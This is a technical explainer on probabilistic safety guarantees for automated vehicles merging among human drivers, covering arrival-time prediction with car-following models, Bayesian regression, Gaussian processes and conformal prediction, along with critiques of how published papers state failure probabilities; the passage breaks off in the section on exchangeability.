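# Safety guarantees from learned predictions of human drivers' arrival times in mixed traffic

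## Merging among human drivers and what a safety guarantee must state

A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) drives itself and exchanges data with other vehicles or roadside equipment. A human-driven vehicle (HDV) does not transmit its driver's plans. Mixed traffic contains both kinds of vehicle. *Stochastic Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, by Le, Chalaki and colleagues, cites a forecast that no road network will consist of CAVs alone before 2060.

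Merging is one of the harder manoeuvres in mixed traffic. A CAV on an entry ramp has to join a lane of human drivers when none of them is about to occupy the same stretch of road. The drivers don't tell the CAV their plans, so its software has to predict when each of them will reach the merging point and leave a margin for error. Several research groups now quantify this margin by stating that, with a probability of 95% for example, the CAV and the human-driven vehicle will stay at least a given number of seconds apart. How useful such a guarantee is depends on the data, the model of the driver and exactly what the probability refers to.

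### The control zone and the hidden driver

Researchers usually confine the problem to a control zone, the stretch of road around a merge or crossing where sensors observe the vehicles and CAVs follow planned trajectories. In the simulations of Le and colleagues, the control zone begins 350 m before the merging point and ends 80 m beyond it. The system starts recording how each human drives in a 70 m buffer zone upstream. A CAV with too little road before the merging point can change its arrival time only by braking sharply, and the disturbance travels back through the traffic behind it. In these simulations, 350 m was roughly the shortest approach that prevented congestion.

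A coordinator, typically a computer near the road, gathers positions and speeds in the zone and sends them to the CAVs. According to *Teaching Cars to Drive* (Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos, 2025), the measurements can come from the CAVs' own sensors, loop detectors in the road or drones. *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* (Mertens and Buchholz, 2025) assumes roadside sensors that cover an area about 100 m across. *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025) reviews one approach in which the coordinator also sets the order in which vehicles merge, but only the CAVs are bound by it. In *Control, Learning, and Optimization Methods for Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems in Transportation*, Cassandras, Johansson and Malikopoulos therefore look for sequences in which a CAV merges ahead of another CAV, or with no vehicle close behind it, so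 that its safety does not depend on a human's cooperation. They find that such a sequence always exists, though it may depart from the rule that the vehicle nearest the merging point goes first.

Most of this work assumes that the measured positions and speeds are correct. This is tolerable for a first analysis because a position error of 2 m, for a car at 20 m/s, shifts the arrival time by only 0.1 s. The driver is a much larger source of error. Bang, Dave and Malikopoulos (2024), in *Safe Merging in Mixed Traffic with Confidence*, represent each driver by a hidden internal state, which stands for current intent and includes aggression and attentiveness, plus a random impulse at every moment. The CAV receives the positions and speeds of the driver and the neighbouring vehicles, but not the internal state or the impulse, so two drivers with identical measurements can do different things three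 seconds later. In town, Mertens and Buchholz also have to treat a human's turning direction as unknown.

A roundabout experiment gives a rough idea of how much it helps to know another vehicle's intentions. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) took recordings of 1,264 human-driven vehicles at a real roundabout and replaced them all, in simulation, with CAVs that shared their states and routes. An entering human driver was equally likely to give way or go first when the circulating vehicle was 3.89 s from arriving, compared with 1.39 s for a simulated CAV. Shared routes explain only part of this difference, because the CAVs also ignored the right of way and sometimes made the circulating vehicle brake. Still, a CAV among human drivers loses most of this advantage because they don't broadcast their routes, so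 it must rely on a prediction.

### Two arrival times and a gap

A full plan for a merge involves two trajectories, each a curve of position against time. But a highway vehicle that never stops or reverses passes each point of the road exactly once, so planners can describe the conflict at the merging point with just two numbers, the arrival time T of the CAV and the arrival time τ of the HDV. *Mixed Traffic* (2025) similarly treats the case of a CAV that has stopped at a red light and is waiting to join the main road, comparing the CAV's time to the conflict point with that of the nearest oncoming vehicle.

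On the CAV's side the reduction also makes planning cheap. Le and colleagues use the trajectory that needs the least control effort, measured by squared acceleration, and as long as no limit on speed, acceleration or spacing interferes, its position is a cubic polynomial in time:

p(t) = φ₃t³ + φ₂t² + φ₁t + φ₀

Four conditions determine the four constants: position and speed at the entry of the control zone, position at the exit, and zero acceleration at the exit. Once the planner picks the exit time, the rest of the trajectory follows, including T, so the planner can search for a safe merge by varying only the exit time.

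The basic safety condition is

|T − τ| ≥ g,

where g is the required time gap, the smallest permitted difference between the two arrival times. The condition applies in both directions, since the CAV may go ahead of the human or behind. A typical value for g is 2.5 s, which is the setting in the preprint of Le and colleagues' paper, *Stochastic Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023).

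Suppose a human driver will reach the merging point at exactly 10.0 s, with g = 2.5 s. The CAV must then arrive no later than 7.5 s or no earlier than 12.5 s, which leaves a forbidden window of 5.0 s around one car. If the CAV is 200 m from the merging point, it must average at least 26.7 m/s (96 km/h) to go first or at most 16 m/s (58 km/h) to go second. If a second human driver arrives at 14.0 s, the CAV also cannot arrive between 11.5 s and 16.5 s. This window overlaps the first, so the CAV cannot merge between the two drivers. It could do so only if they arrived at least 5.0 s apart.

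That would be the entire problem if τ were known, but the planner has to predict it. Suppose the driver is also 200 m away, travelling at 20 m/s, and the planner predicts an arrival time of 10.0 s by assuming constant speed. If the driver then slows down and averages 17 m/s, the true arrival time is 11.8 s, and a CAV that planned to arrive at 12.5 s gets there 0.7 s after the human instead of 2.5 s.

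Early work on cooperative merging had already identified this error. Shao and Rios-Torres (2020), in *Traffic Prediction for Merging Coordination Control in Mixed Traffic Scenarios*, started from a merging controller that assumed every human driver in the control zone kept a constant speed. They thought this assumption adequate in light traffic but doubtful in dense traffic. Their replacement models traffic rather like a fluid. It divides the road into 20 m cells, estimates the density and speed in each cell from data the CAVs report, and predicts the flow in half-second steps. It then moves each HDV through the predicted flow, and the time the HDV takes to reach the merging zone is its predicted arrival time.

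They tested this in the traffic simulator VISSIM with shares of CAVs from 10% to 90%. At most of these shares, the average arrival-time error was less than half of that from assuming constant speed. But the drivers were simulated and the predictions did not yet feed into the merging controller, so the experiment could not show that merges became safer. Average error is also the wrong quantity for a guarantee. Whether a planner can keep a 2.5 s gap depends on how often the error exceeds one or two seconds, and a method can halve the average error while still making rare large errors. *Cooperative control method for freeway ramp merging in mixed traffic environments* (2026) still attributes the difficulty of merging to the random and uncooperative behaviour of human drivers.

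### From recorded drivers to a claim

A safety claim about a merge depends on several earlier steps. Engineers first fit a predictor to data, usually recorded trajectories of real or simulated drivers. The predictor takes a driver's recent motion and returns a single arrival time, such as 10.0 s. Because this number does not show how large the error might be, the next step is to put an interval around it. Some methods derive the interval from an assumed probability distribution, while conformal prediction uses the predictor's errors on trajectories that were not used for fitting. The important property of either interval is its coverage, the probability that it contains the true arrival time.

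The planner then uses the interval as a safety margin. If the interval extends 1.0 s either side of the predicted arrival time, the planner adds 1.0 s to the required gap and keeps |T − 10.0| ≥ 3.5, so the CAV arrives at 6.5 s or earlier, or at 13.5 s or later. This leaves a gap of at least 2.5 s if the human driver arrives between 9.0 s and 11.0 s. Engineers call this step constraint tightening because it replaces a condition on the uncertain true arrival time with a stricter condition on the known prediction. They use it to try to satisfy a chance constraint, which requires the gap to hold with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the permitted failure probability.

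The plan comes next and is usually revised along the way. In simulations by Le and colleagues, some CAVs that kept the trajectory computed at the entry of the control zone violated the safety constraints because the human drivers did not drive as predicted. With replanning, the CAVs avoided those conflicts. The safety claim comes last, so an error in any earlier step carries into it. For example, if the predicted arrival-time interval is too narrow, the safety margin will be too small even if the planner's calculations are correct.

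One kind of upstream error is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions that produced the data and those the vehicle meets in use. Drivers recorded on a dry motorway may brake earlier or keep other distances in rain, and intervals based on the dry recordings may then be too narrow. Xu and colleagues' results show how much a change of place alone can matter, although they concern learned driving policies, not predictors. Without a safety filter, their safest policies collided 0.05 times per kilometre on the map they had trained on and 0.59 times per kilometre on a new map, about twelve times as often.

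A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters describes how people really drive. For example, the constant-speed model has one parameter, the speed, and no value of it fits a driver who cruises and then brakes. Recording more such drivers would give a more precise estimate of the best constant speed but leave the model just as wrong. Bang and colleagues object that the performance guarantees of planners built on a fixed driver model may fail in practice if people drive differently from the model. Misspecification can occur even on the motorway where the data were collected, with no change in the weather or the road.

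### The event, the unit and the probability

No one can check the claim "safe with 99.9% probability" without knowing which event has that probability and over what stretch of driving.

In most of this literature, the guaranteed event is the gap |T − τ| ≥ g at the merging point, and violating it does not necessarily mean a crash. If the CAV in the example arrives at 12.4 s, it violates the gap by a tenth of a second, which no driver would notice. If it arrives at 10.1 s, the two cars are probably in contact. Each case counts as one violation. The vehicles of Xu and colleagues routinely entered the roundabout ahead of traffic less than 2.5 s away, and none collided. Those times were measured when the entering car was still 11.3 m short of the merge point, so they are not gaps in the sense of g, but they do show that cars can come close in time without colliding. Converting a violation rate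 into a crash rate would require knowing how large the violations are and how often somebody brakes in time.

A guarantee about the time gap at the merging point does not rule out a crash, because it covers only that point. Suppose a CAV reaches the merging point 2.5 s after a human driving at a steady 20 m/s, who is then 50 m ahead. If the CAV holds a speed of 25 m/s, it hits the human's car about ten seconds later. Le and colleagues therefore impose separate rear-end constraints along the road both before and after the merging point.

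Two systems with the same advertised ε can offer quite different protection, because the event that ε refers to is partly a design choice. Cassandras and colleagues require a minimum distance between the vehicles rather than a fixed difference between arrival times. The distance must be at least φv + δ, where v is the speed of the vehicle behind, φ is a reaction time of 1.8 s and δ allows for the vehicles' length. If a CAV arrives 2.2 s after the human and both travel at 20 m/s, the distance between them is 44 m. With δ = 5 m the rule requires 41 m, so the merge passes, although it fails the 2.5 s test.

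The unit of a failure probability causes more confusion than the event it describes. The probability may apply to each prediction, each merge or each hour of driving, and the same ε means something very different in each case. If ε = 0.001 for each 10-second horizon and the horizons run back to back, an hour contains 360 horizons and the expected number of violations is 0.36, or one in about 2.8 hours of driving. Dependence between horizons would not change this average, but it could change the chance of an hour without any violation, which is about 70% if the horizons are independent.

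If the same ε applies to each merge instead, a car that merges ten times a day averages one violation every hundred days.

| ε | applied to every 10 s of driving | applied to every merge, ten merges a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | one violation in 100 s | one a day |
| 0.05 | one in 200 s | one in two days |
| 0.001 | one in 2.8 hours | one in 100 days |

These are the averages when the failure probability equals ε. A guarantee sets ε as an upper limit, so the true failure rate may be lower.

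Converting a miss rate per prediction into one per merge is harder, because a planner makes many predictions about the same driver. Shao and Rios-Torres update theirs every half second, which gives 40 predictions for a vehicle that takes 20 s to cross the control zone. If each misses with probability 0.001, the probability of at least one miss during the crossing is between 0.001, if all the misses fall on the same few drivers, and 0.04, if no driver has more than one. Errors about one driver tend to occur together, which favours the lower end, but we can't determine the probability within that range from the per-prediction rate alone. The guarantee of Bang and colleagues is also per-prediction. It holds at any given planning moment, but doesn't give a probability for a whole merge or an hour of merging.

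The designer sets ε. The preprint *Stochastic Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* uses a probability of 0.95 for satisfying its constraints, or ε = 0.05. That is reasonable for a simulation study, and it makes the effect of the margin easy to see. On a public road, an ε of 0.05 per merge would mean that one merge in twenty violated the required gap, and the 0.95 does not measure how many of those violations would end in braking and how many in a collision.

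## Predicting arrival time with a car-following model

A planner needs both a predicted arrival time and a measure of its uncertainty. In *Stochastic Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Le, Chalaki, Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos obtain both from a car-following model, a rule that predicts a driver's motion from the motion of the car in front. The 2023 preprint and the 2024 version in a control-engineering journal use the same mathematics, and both understate the uncertainty, which makes the stated 95% too optimistic.

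### A delayed copy of the car in front

The traffic researcher G. F. Newell proposed the underlying model in 2002. It assumes that a driver repeats the trajectory of the car in front, a little later and a little further back:

p_k(t) = p_j(t − τ_k) − wτ_k

Here p_k is the position of human driver k, and p_j is the position of the car in front. The driver's time shift τ_k is usually between one and two seconds and is distinct from the arrival time τ. The constant w is the speed at which a slowdown travels backwards through a line of cars.

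Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, with τ_k = 1.6 s and w = 3.33 m/s. The driver then stays (15 + 3.33) × 1.6 = 29.3 m behind the car in front and passes any point on the road 1.96 s after it. If the car in front reaches the merging point at 8.04 s, the model predicts that the driver will arrive at 10.0 s.

The review *Car-Following Models* (2023) describes Newell's model as very simple compared with other models but often much more accurate than many of them. A known fault is that a disturbance in the model passes from car to car without growing or fading, whereas in real traffic a small change of speed tends to grow along the line.

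Le and colleagues treat w as a constant and choose it from the traffic volume. At 1,200 vehicles per hour, they use 3.33 m/s, which is intended to represent an average spacing of 10 m between stationary cars. But with this value, a driver with a time shift of 1.6 s would stop only 5.3 m behind the car in front, measured between rear bumpers, which is barely more than a car's length. Field data from China, discussed below, fit a value of about 6.4 m/s. Because the planner also uses w to calculate τ_k from the observed spacing, the error cancels completely at a steady speed and partly when the speed changes. If traffic slows from 15 to 10 m/s, the lower value of w makes each driver's predicted arrival about 0.1 s too early.

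At a merge, it isn't obvious which car a driver is following. In the last 100 m before the merging point, Le and colleagues project the vehicles on the other road onto the driver's road and treat the nearest vehicle ahead as the one being followed, even if it is a CAV on the ramp. If there is no vehicle ahead, they use an imaginary one moving at the driver's recent average speed.

### Learning the time shift from twenty observations

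The group's earlier paper, *Coordination for Connected Automated Vehicles at Merging Roadways in Mixed Traffic Environment* (2023), used Newell's model with constants averaged from past data and gave no uncertainty for its predictions. The later method estimates τ_k separately for each driver, starting in the 70 m buffer zone. At each sampling time the coordinator has the positions of both cars, so it can solve Newell's equation for the driver's current time shift. There is only one solution as long as the car in front keeps moving forward.

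Bayesian linear regression then turns these observations into a prediction. It fits a linear relation, here

τ_k = θ₀ + θ₁p_k + θ₂p_j + e,

and returns a probability distribution for the coefficients θ instead of single values. The noise e is Gaussian with variance 1/β, and before any data arrive each coefficient has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/α. Collect the inputs (1, p_k, p_j) in a matrix X, with one column per observation, and the observed time shifts in a vector Y. After the data arrive, the coefficients have covariance Σ and mean m:

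Σ = (βXXᵀ + αI)⁻¹,  m = βΣXY

For a new input x, the predicted time shift has mean mᵀx and variance xᵀΣx + 1/β. The term xᵀΣx is the uncertainty about the coefficients, which shrinks as observations accumulate, and 1/β is the variation in the driver's own behaviour, which more data won't reduce. The computation is light because it involves only three coefficients and, in the preprint's settings, 20 observations.

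Le and colleagues demonstrate the regression on one driver from a public dataset recorded by Lyft, whose time shift varies between 1.4 and 1.8 s. They train it on the first 20 observations and retrain it when the predicted uncertainty becomes too high or an observation falls outside the 95% interval. This shows that the method can follow a real driver, but data from one driver aren't enough to tell how often the intervals contain the observed time shift.

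It is harder to predict the time shift at the merging point, up to 350 m further on, which the planner needs. The regression takes the driver's position as an input, and that future position depends on the time shift. Le and colleagues found the resulting equation intractable, so they predict τ_k once, at the entry of the control zone, and use that mean and variance for the rest of the approach. At 15 m/s the approach lasts 23 s, while the observations in the buffer zone cover less than 5 s.

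Real drivers change their time shift over such periods. Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Car following behavioral stochasticity analysis and modelling*, measured it in two sets of road experiments in China, one with a line of 25 cars and one with a line of five. In the examples they show, the standard deviation of a single driver's time shift ranges from 0.07 to 0.59 s. One driver's time shift had a standard deviation of 0.35 s even though the speed of the car ahead varied by only 0.07 m/s, and the same driver could behave differently from run to run behind a car at the same speed. Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, used two other models and recordings from city traffic, and similarly found that a large part of the calibration error came from variation within a driver rather than differences between drivers.

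In the stochastic model that Tian and colleagues fitted to the 25-car data, a driver's time shift changes every 1.1 s by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.06 s. The standard deviation of the accumulated change is about 0.12 s over the 5 s in the buffer zone and 0.28 s over the 23 s to the merging point. A regression trained in the buffer zone would therefore tend to underestimate how much the time shift can change before the driver arrives.

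The time shift captures even less of the uncertainty for a driver with nobody ahead. The calculation fixes the imaginary car's speed, so the variance has no term for changes in the driver's speed. A driver who averages 14 m/s instead of 15 m/s over 350 m arrives 1.7 s late, several times a typical error in the time shift.

### From a standard deviation to a margin

The mean and variance of the arrival time determine the margin that the chance constraint needs. Suppose the human driver's arrival time τ is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A CAV that goes second, at time T, keeps the gap if τ ≤ T − g. The probability of this is Φ((T − g − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Setting this to at least 1 − ε and solving for T gives

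T ≥ μ + g + zσ, with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − ε).

A CAV that goes first needs T ≤ μ − g − zσ for the same reason. The tightened constraint is therefore

|T − μ| ≥ g + zσ

With μ = 10.0 s, g = 2.5 s and σ = 0.5 s, a probability of 95% gives z = 1.645 and a margin of 0.82 s. The earliest time the CAV can go second moves from 12.5 s to 13.32 s, and the latest time it can go first moves from 7.5 s to 6.68 s. The interval of 0.82 s either side of the prediction covers only 90% of arrivals, but this is enough because a human who arrives earlier than predicted only widens the gap to a CAV that goes second.

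For a failure probability of ε = 10⁻⁸, nearly all of the apparent protection comes from the Gaussian assumption. Under that assumption, z is 5.61 and the CAV can go second at about 15.3 s, only two seconds later than for ε = 0.05. Twenty observations give no information about the shape of a distribution so far from its mean. If the planner used only the mean and the standard deviation and assumed no shape, Cantelli's inequality would require z = √(1/ε − 1). The margin would then be 2.2 s for ε = 0.05 and 5,000 s, or 83 minutes, for ε = 10⁻⁸.

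Le and colleagues tighten the constraint on the distance between cars on the same road in the same way. That constraint holds with the chosen probability at each moment separately, which is a weaker guarantee than holding with that probability throughout the approach.

### A factor missing from the variance

The value of σ is too small even if Newell's model is correct and the regression estimates the time shift perfectly. Setting p_k = 0 at the merging point in Newell's equation gives the arrival time

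τ = t_j(wτ_k) + τ_k,

where t_j(x) is the time at which the car in front is x metres past the merging point. The preprint sets the standard deviation of τ equal to that of τ_k, and the published version does the same. But τ_k appears twice in the formula, because a driver with a longer time shift also leaves more distance. If the car in front travels at speed v, it takes wτ_k/v to cover the distance wτ_k, so

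τ = t_j(0) + (1 + w/v)τ_k.

The standard deviation of the arrival time is therefore (1 + w/v) times that of the time shift. This is exact at constant speed and a first-order approximation otherwise. The same factor follows from the paper's result for position. At constant speed, the standard deviation of position is (v + w) times that of τ_k, and dividing by v converts it to time.

At w = 3.33 m/s and v = 15 m/s, the factor is 1.22. If the time shift has a standard deviation of 0.5 s, the arrival time has a standard deviation of 0.61 s, and the CAV should wait until 13.51 s instead of 13.32 s. If it waits only until 13.32 s, the gap fails in 8.9% of cases instead of 5%. The factor grows as traffic slows and reaches 1.67 at 5 m/s, where the same margin would fail in 16% of cases.

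Both versions also contain two slips that matter to anyone who implements the method as printed. The chance constraint for the merge compares the times when the vehicles leave the control zone instead of the times when they reach the merging point. The formula for when a car at constant speed reaches a given position multiplies by a constant that it should subtract before dividing by the speed.

### Uncertainty along a line of cars

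A human driver often follows another human, whose arrival time is also uncertain. Le and colleagues leave this uncertainty out with what they call the zero-variance method, which replaces any random input to the regression with its mean and treats its variance as zero. The predicted uncertainty in each driver's arrival time then depends only on that driver's own time shift.

Newell's model makes it easy to see what this omits. If n human drivers follow a CAV at constant speed v, and the CAV reaches the merging point at time t₀, the last driver arrives at

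τ = t₀ + (1 + w/v)(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_n).

Suppose the time shifts of four followers at the merge each differ from the prediction by an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 s. Because variances of independent errors add, the sum of the time shifts has a standard deviation of √4 × 0.3 = 0.6 s. The zero-variance method gives 0.3 s for the fourth driver, the same as for the first. With the factor of 1.22 included, the correct standard deviation of the fourth driver's arrival time is 0.73 s.

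The table shows how often the gap would fail if the errors were Gaussian but the planner's standard deviation were too small by these factors. The margins are for a planner that uses σ = 0.5 s.

| Stated ε | Margin | True ε, 1.22 times the σ used | True ε, 2 times the σ used | True ε, 2.44 times the σ used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.82 s | 0.089 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.16 s | 0.028 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
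| 0.001 | 1.55 s | 0.0057 | 0.061 | 0.10 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 2.81 s | 0.0000022 | 0.0025 | 0.011 |

For the fourth driver in the line, a stated probability of 95% is actually about 75%. The ratio of the true failure rate to the stated rate ε grows as ε gets smaller.

The 25-car experiments by Tian and colleagues support the idea that errors accumulate. Variation in speed grew along the line, quickly at first and then more slowly. A model with independent errors for each driver reproduced this pattern well. In that model, the standard deviation of speed grows roughly with the square root of the driver's place in the line. The experiments measured speeds, not arrival times at a merge, so they don't confirm the figure of 0.6 s. Errors can also grow faster than the square root of place in the line. If the first driver in the line has nobody ahead and arrives 1.7 s late, everyone behind will tend to be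 late by a similar amount.

Le and colleagues give two reasons for the simplification. Full propagation could make the constraints overly conservative when there are few CAVs, and it would complicate the computation because the predicted positions are generally not Gaussian. The first concern is reasonable, since wide margins around every human driver might leave a CAV nowhere to merge. But it doesn't show that the uncertainty is small, and long lines of human drivers are most common when CAVs are rare. If vehicles arrive in random order and 40% are CAVs, about 22% of human drivers have at least three other humans directly ahead, compared with 0.8% when 80% are CAVs. The computational reason is weaker for arrival times than for positions, because at constant speed the errors add as in the formula above, so the planner would need only one extra addition per car.

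The published version makes the same assumption. A later University of Delaware dissertation, *Mixed traffic control and coordination*, includes the same combination of Newell's model, Bayesian regression, probabilistic constraints and replanning among its three contributions.

### When the CAV makes a new plan

Predictions made at the entry can be wrong, so at each time step the coordinator computes the time shift that each human driver is actually using and compares it with the interval from the last stored prediction (80% in the preprint). If a time shift falls outside the interval, the coordinator retrains the regression, predicts new arrival times and computes new trajectories for the affected CAVs. These are the CAVs behind the driver on the same road, and those on the other road whose planned merging time is later than the driver's predicted arrival time minus g.

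An 80% interval produces frequent false alarms, because an observation falls outside it 20% of the time even if the regression is exactly right. With four human drivers in the control zone and independent errors, the chance of at least one alarm at any check is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. A driver's time shift changes slowly, so the alarms would come in clusters, and retraining moves the interval to match the driver's current behavior. A false alarm mainly uses extra computing time. Le and colleagues report at most 0.2 s per time step at 1,200 vehicles per hour on a desktop-class computer, so a sensitive trigger is practical. A 95% interval would cut false alarms to 5% of observations but would take longer to detect a real change in a driver's behavior.

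How much the trigger helps depends on when the driver changes speed. In the earlier example, a driver 200 m away slows from 20 to 17 m/s and arrives 1.8 s late. If the time shift has a standard deviation of 0.3 s, the 80% interval extends 0.38 s either side of the prediction. With nobody ahead, the driver falls behind the imaginary car by 3 m every second, which increases the time shift in Newell's equation by 0.13 s per second. The observation therefore leaves the interval after about 3 s, when the driver is still 149 m from the merging point and the CAV has nearly nine seconds to adjust.

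If the driver keeps to 20 m/s until 40 m before the merging point and then brakes at 4 m/s², the driver arrives 0.76 s late, and the alarm comes only 0.65 s before arrival. A CAV that planned to follow with the 95% margin for σ = 0.3 s, which is 0.49 s, would have a gap of about 2.2 s if it kept to its plan. It may still have time to brake, but the margin has to cover most of a change this late. Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos describe the same general scheme for mixed traffic, in which a CAV replans once a human's deviation exceeds a set threshold, and any such threshold causes some delay.

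### What the simulations measured

Le and colleagues tested the planner in VISSIM. They ran three traffic volumes with five shares of CAVs and collected data for 500 s in each simulation. The simulated humans followed the Wiedemann model, which represents how drivers perceive and react to the cars around them, and neither road had priority at the merge. The preprint lists the average travel times in seconds:

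| Vehicles per hour | No CAVs | 40% CAVs | 60% CAVs | 80% CAVs | All CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 23.9 | 22.4 | 22.3 | 21.2 | 20.4 |
| 1,000 | 25.6 | 23.4 | 22.7 | 21.6 | 21.0 |
| 1,200 | 29.1 | 25.0 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 21.7 |

At 1,200 vehicles per hour, the reduction ranges from 14.1% with 40% CAVs to 25.4% with CAVs alone, so the first 40% provides more than half of the total gain. At 800 vehicles per hour, the reduction with 40% CAVs is only 6%, because there is less congestion to remove. The published version adds acceleration measurements, which show smoother driving as the share of CAVs rises.

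There is much less evidence on safety. In simulations with 60% CAVs, replanning prevented one CAV from getting too close to a human driver ahead on its own road, and another from getting too close to a human driver entering from the other road. In these cases, the trajectory planned at the entry was not safe enough by itself, even though the chance constraint was meant to allow for prediction errors. The examples don't show how often this happens.

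Le and colleagues separately compare trajectories with and without the probabilistic margin. The trajectories with the margin stay out of the "unsafe region", but this region is defined as the set of times and positions that violate the tightened constraint. Any planner that enforces the constraint therefore stays out of the region, even if the margin is too narrow for the drivers.

The paper does not report how often the humans arrived inside their predicted intervals or how often the actual gap fell below 2.5 s. Those counts would have directly tested its claim that CAVs and humans coexist safely. The paper instead supports the claim with example trajectories, mainly those of the first 25 vehicles in each of four simulations.

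The runs were also too short for a strong claim. Assuming one run per setting, the nine runs with mixed traffic contained about 750 CAVs. Even with no violation among 750 independent merges, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 0.4% per merge. That would support ε = 0.05 under these conditions, but not ε = 0.001.

The simulator has the merit of using Wiedemann's driver model rather than Newell's, so the planner was tested against a driver model different from its own. But the test still used simulated drivers on a simple merge, with accurate measurements and no distracted or reckless behaviour beyond what the software generates. Le and colleagues plan a test in which people drive robotic vehicles.

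### Gaussian-process models of the driver

Other groups replace the linear regression with a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth curve of any shape to data and gives more uncertain predictions where there are few examples. *Enhancing Safety in Mixed Traffic* (Wang, Pant and colleagues, 2024) uses one to predict the speed of a human driver following a line of automated vehicles. A simple formula predicts the speed from the recent speeds of the human's car and the automated vehicle ahead, and the Gaussian process corrects the formula's errors.

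Six drivers followed an automated car on a test track in Ontario. On two recordings held out for testing, the correction reduced the typical speed error by 36%, from 1.08 to 0.69 m/s. *A Tutorial on Gaussian Process Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2024) reports almost the same gain for this kind of model. Part of the improvement may come from the data rather than the method, because Wang and colleagues had fitted the simple formula to three people who were solving algebra problems while driving in a simulator.

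Their controller tightens its constraint in the same way as Le and colleagues' does, but uses distance instead of time. It keeps the human's predicted position at least 10 m + zσ behind the last automated vehicle, with z set for a probability of 95%. The standard deviation σ grows over the prediction horizon, which is better than fixing it at the entry of the control zone. But the calculation treats the speed errors in successive 0.1 s steps as independent. With a speed error of 0.69 m/s, this gives a position error of only 0.3 m after 2 s. If the driver is consistently 0.69 m/s faster than predicted, the position error after 2 s is 1.4 m.

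In simulated emergency braking, the smallest distance between the human-driven and automated vehicles was 10.93 m with the probabilistic margin and 10.07 m without it. The simulated human was the same Gaussian-process model the controller used for prediction, so the test could not reveal errors in the model. Wang and colleagues also observed irregular behaviour by the simulated human, which they attribute to a lack of training data at the speeds where it occurred.

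A single Gaussian distribution poorly describes a driver who will either give way or go first, because its mean may fall between the two likely arrival times, when the driver would not arrive in either case. *Model Predictive Control with Gaussian-Process-Supported Dynamical Constraints for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) handles a similar problem at intersections by training separate models for turning left, turning right and going straight. In *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*, Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025) replace the Gaussian with a tree of possible futures. They list the human driver's possible decisions at a few points in time, let the probability of each depend on what the automated vehicle does, and plan over the resulting tree.

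## Calibrating a neural network's arrival-time predictions

The margins described so far depend on a calculated standard deviation, which a car-following model can get wrong even when the data are good. Bang and colleagues measure the prediction errors instead. They train a neural network to predict arrival times, run it on several hundred recorded drivers left out of the training data, and choose a margin that would have been wide enough for about 90% of them. This technique, split conformal prediction, gives a guarantee that holds for any network, even an inaccurate one. It requires an assumption about how the next driver relates to the recorded ones, but no driver model.

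The paper dates from March 2024 and appears to still be a preprint. The author page *Heeseung Bang* in the computer-science bibliography dblp, updated in January 2026, lists no journal or conference version.

### The network and its data

At each time step the network receives eight numbers, the position and speed of four vehicles: the driver's own, those directly ahead and behind, and the merging vehicle. Two small layers reduce these to six numbers. A long short-term memory (LSTM) cell, a component that carries information from one time step to the next, combines them with its own previous output. It outputs six numbers that summarise everything observed about the driver so far. Bang and colleagues use this summary as a stand-in for the driver's hidden internal state. They took the idea from work on learned models of partly observed systems, including their group's earlier paper *Connected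 and Automated Vehicles in Mixed-Traffic* (2023), which trained a similar network for one CAV merging in front of or behind one human.

Ten output modules then turn the summary into ten arrival times, one for each candidate merging point. The candidates are evenly spaced along the merging lane. Based on its layer sizes, the network has about 1,100 adjustable parameters, which is very few for a neural network.

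The training data come from exiD, a set of vehicle trajectories recorded at motorway entries and exits in Germany. Bang and colleagues use the positions and speeds of vehicles on the merging lane and the lane next to it, sampled every 0.04 s, and train the network to minimise the squared error of its predicted arrival times. The predictions improve as a vehicle approaches because the network has more history to use. The paper doesn't compare them with a simple constant-speed prediction, so we don't know how much the network improves on one. The size of that improvement affects the width of the margin but not the guarantee.

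### From held-out errors to an interval

For one time step and one merging point, the calibration works as follows.

1. Train the network on one set of trajectories, then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on K other trajectories, the calibration set. For each driver k, record the error r_k = |τ_k − μ_k|, where τ_k is the true arrival time and μ_k the predicted one.
3. Sort the K errors from smallest to largest. Let C be the error at rank q = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
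4. For a new driver with predicted arrival time μ, return the interval from μ − C to μ + C.

Bang and colleagues use K = 500 and ε = 0.1. Since 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, C is the 451st smallest error. If that error is 1.0 s, a driver predicted to arrive at 10.0 s gets an interval from 9.0 to 11.0 s.

Each combination of time step and candidate needs its own value of C. A 10-second approach has 250 time steps with 10 candidates each, so it needs 2,500 values, all calculated from the same 500 drivers. At a given time step and candidate, C is the same for every driver, so a steady commuter and a hesitant truck driver get intervals of equal width.

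The rank formula also limits how small ε can be. With K = 500 and ε = 0.001, q is 501, but there are only 500 errors, so the method returns an infinitely wide interval. A finite bound requires K ≥ 1/ε − 1, or at least 999 trajectories for ε = 0.001. With exactly 999, C is the largest error in the set, so a single driver who stopped on the hard shoulder would determine the margin for everybody. For ε = 10⁻⁸, where the Gaussian formula produced a margin from 20 observations, conformal prediction needs 99,999,999 trajectories.

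### Why the rank guarantees coverage

The guarantee depends on exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define random variables Z₁, …, Z_n as exchangeable if, for every reordering π of the numbers 1 to n,

(Z₁, …, Z_n) has the same joint distribution as (Z_π(1), …, Z_π(n)).

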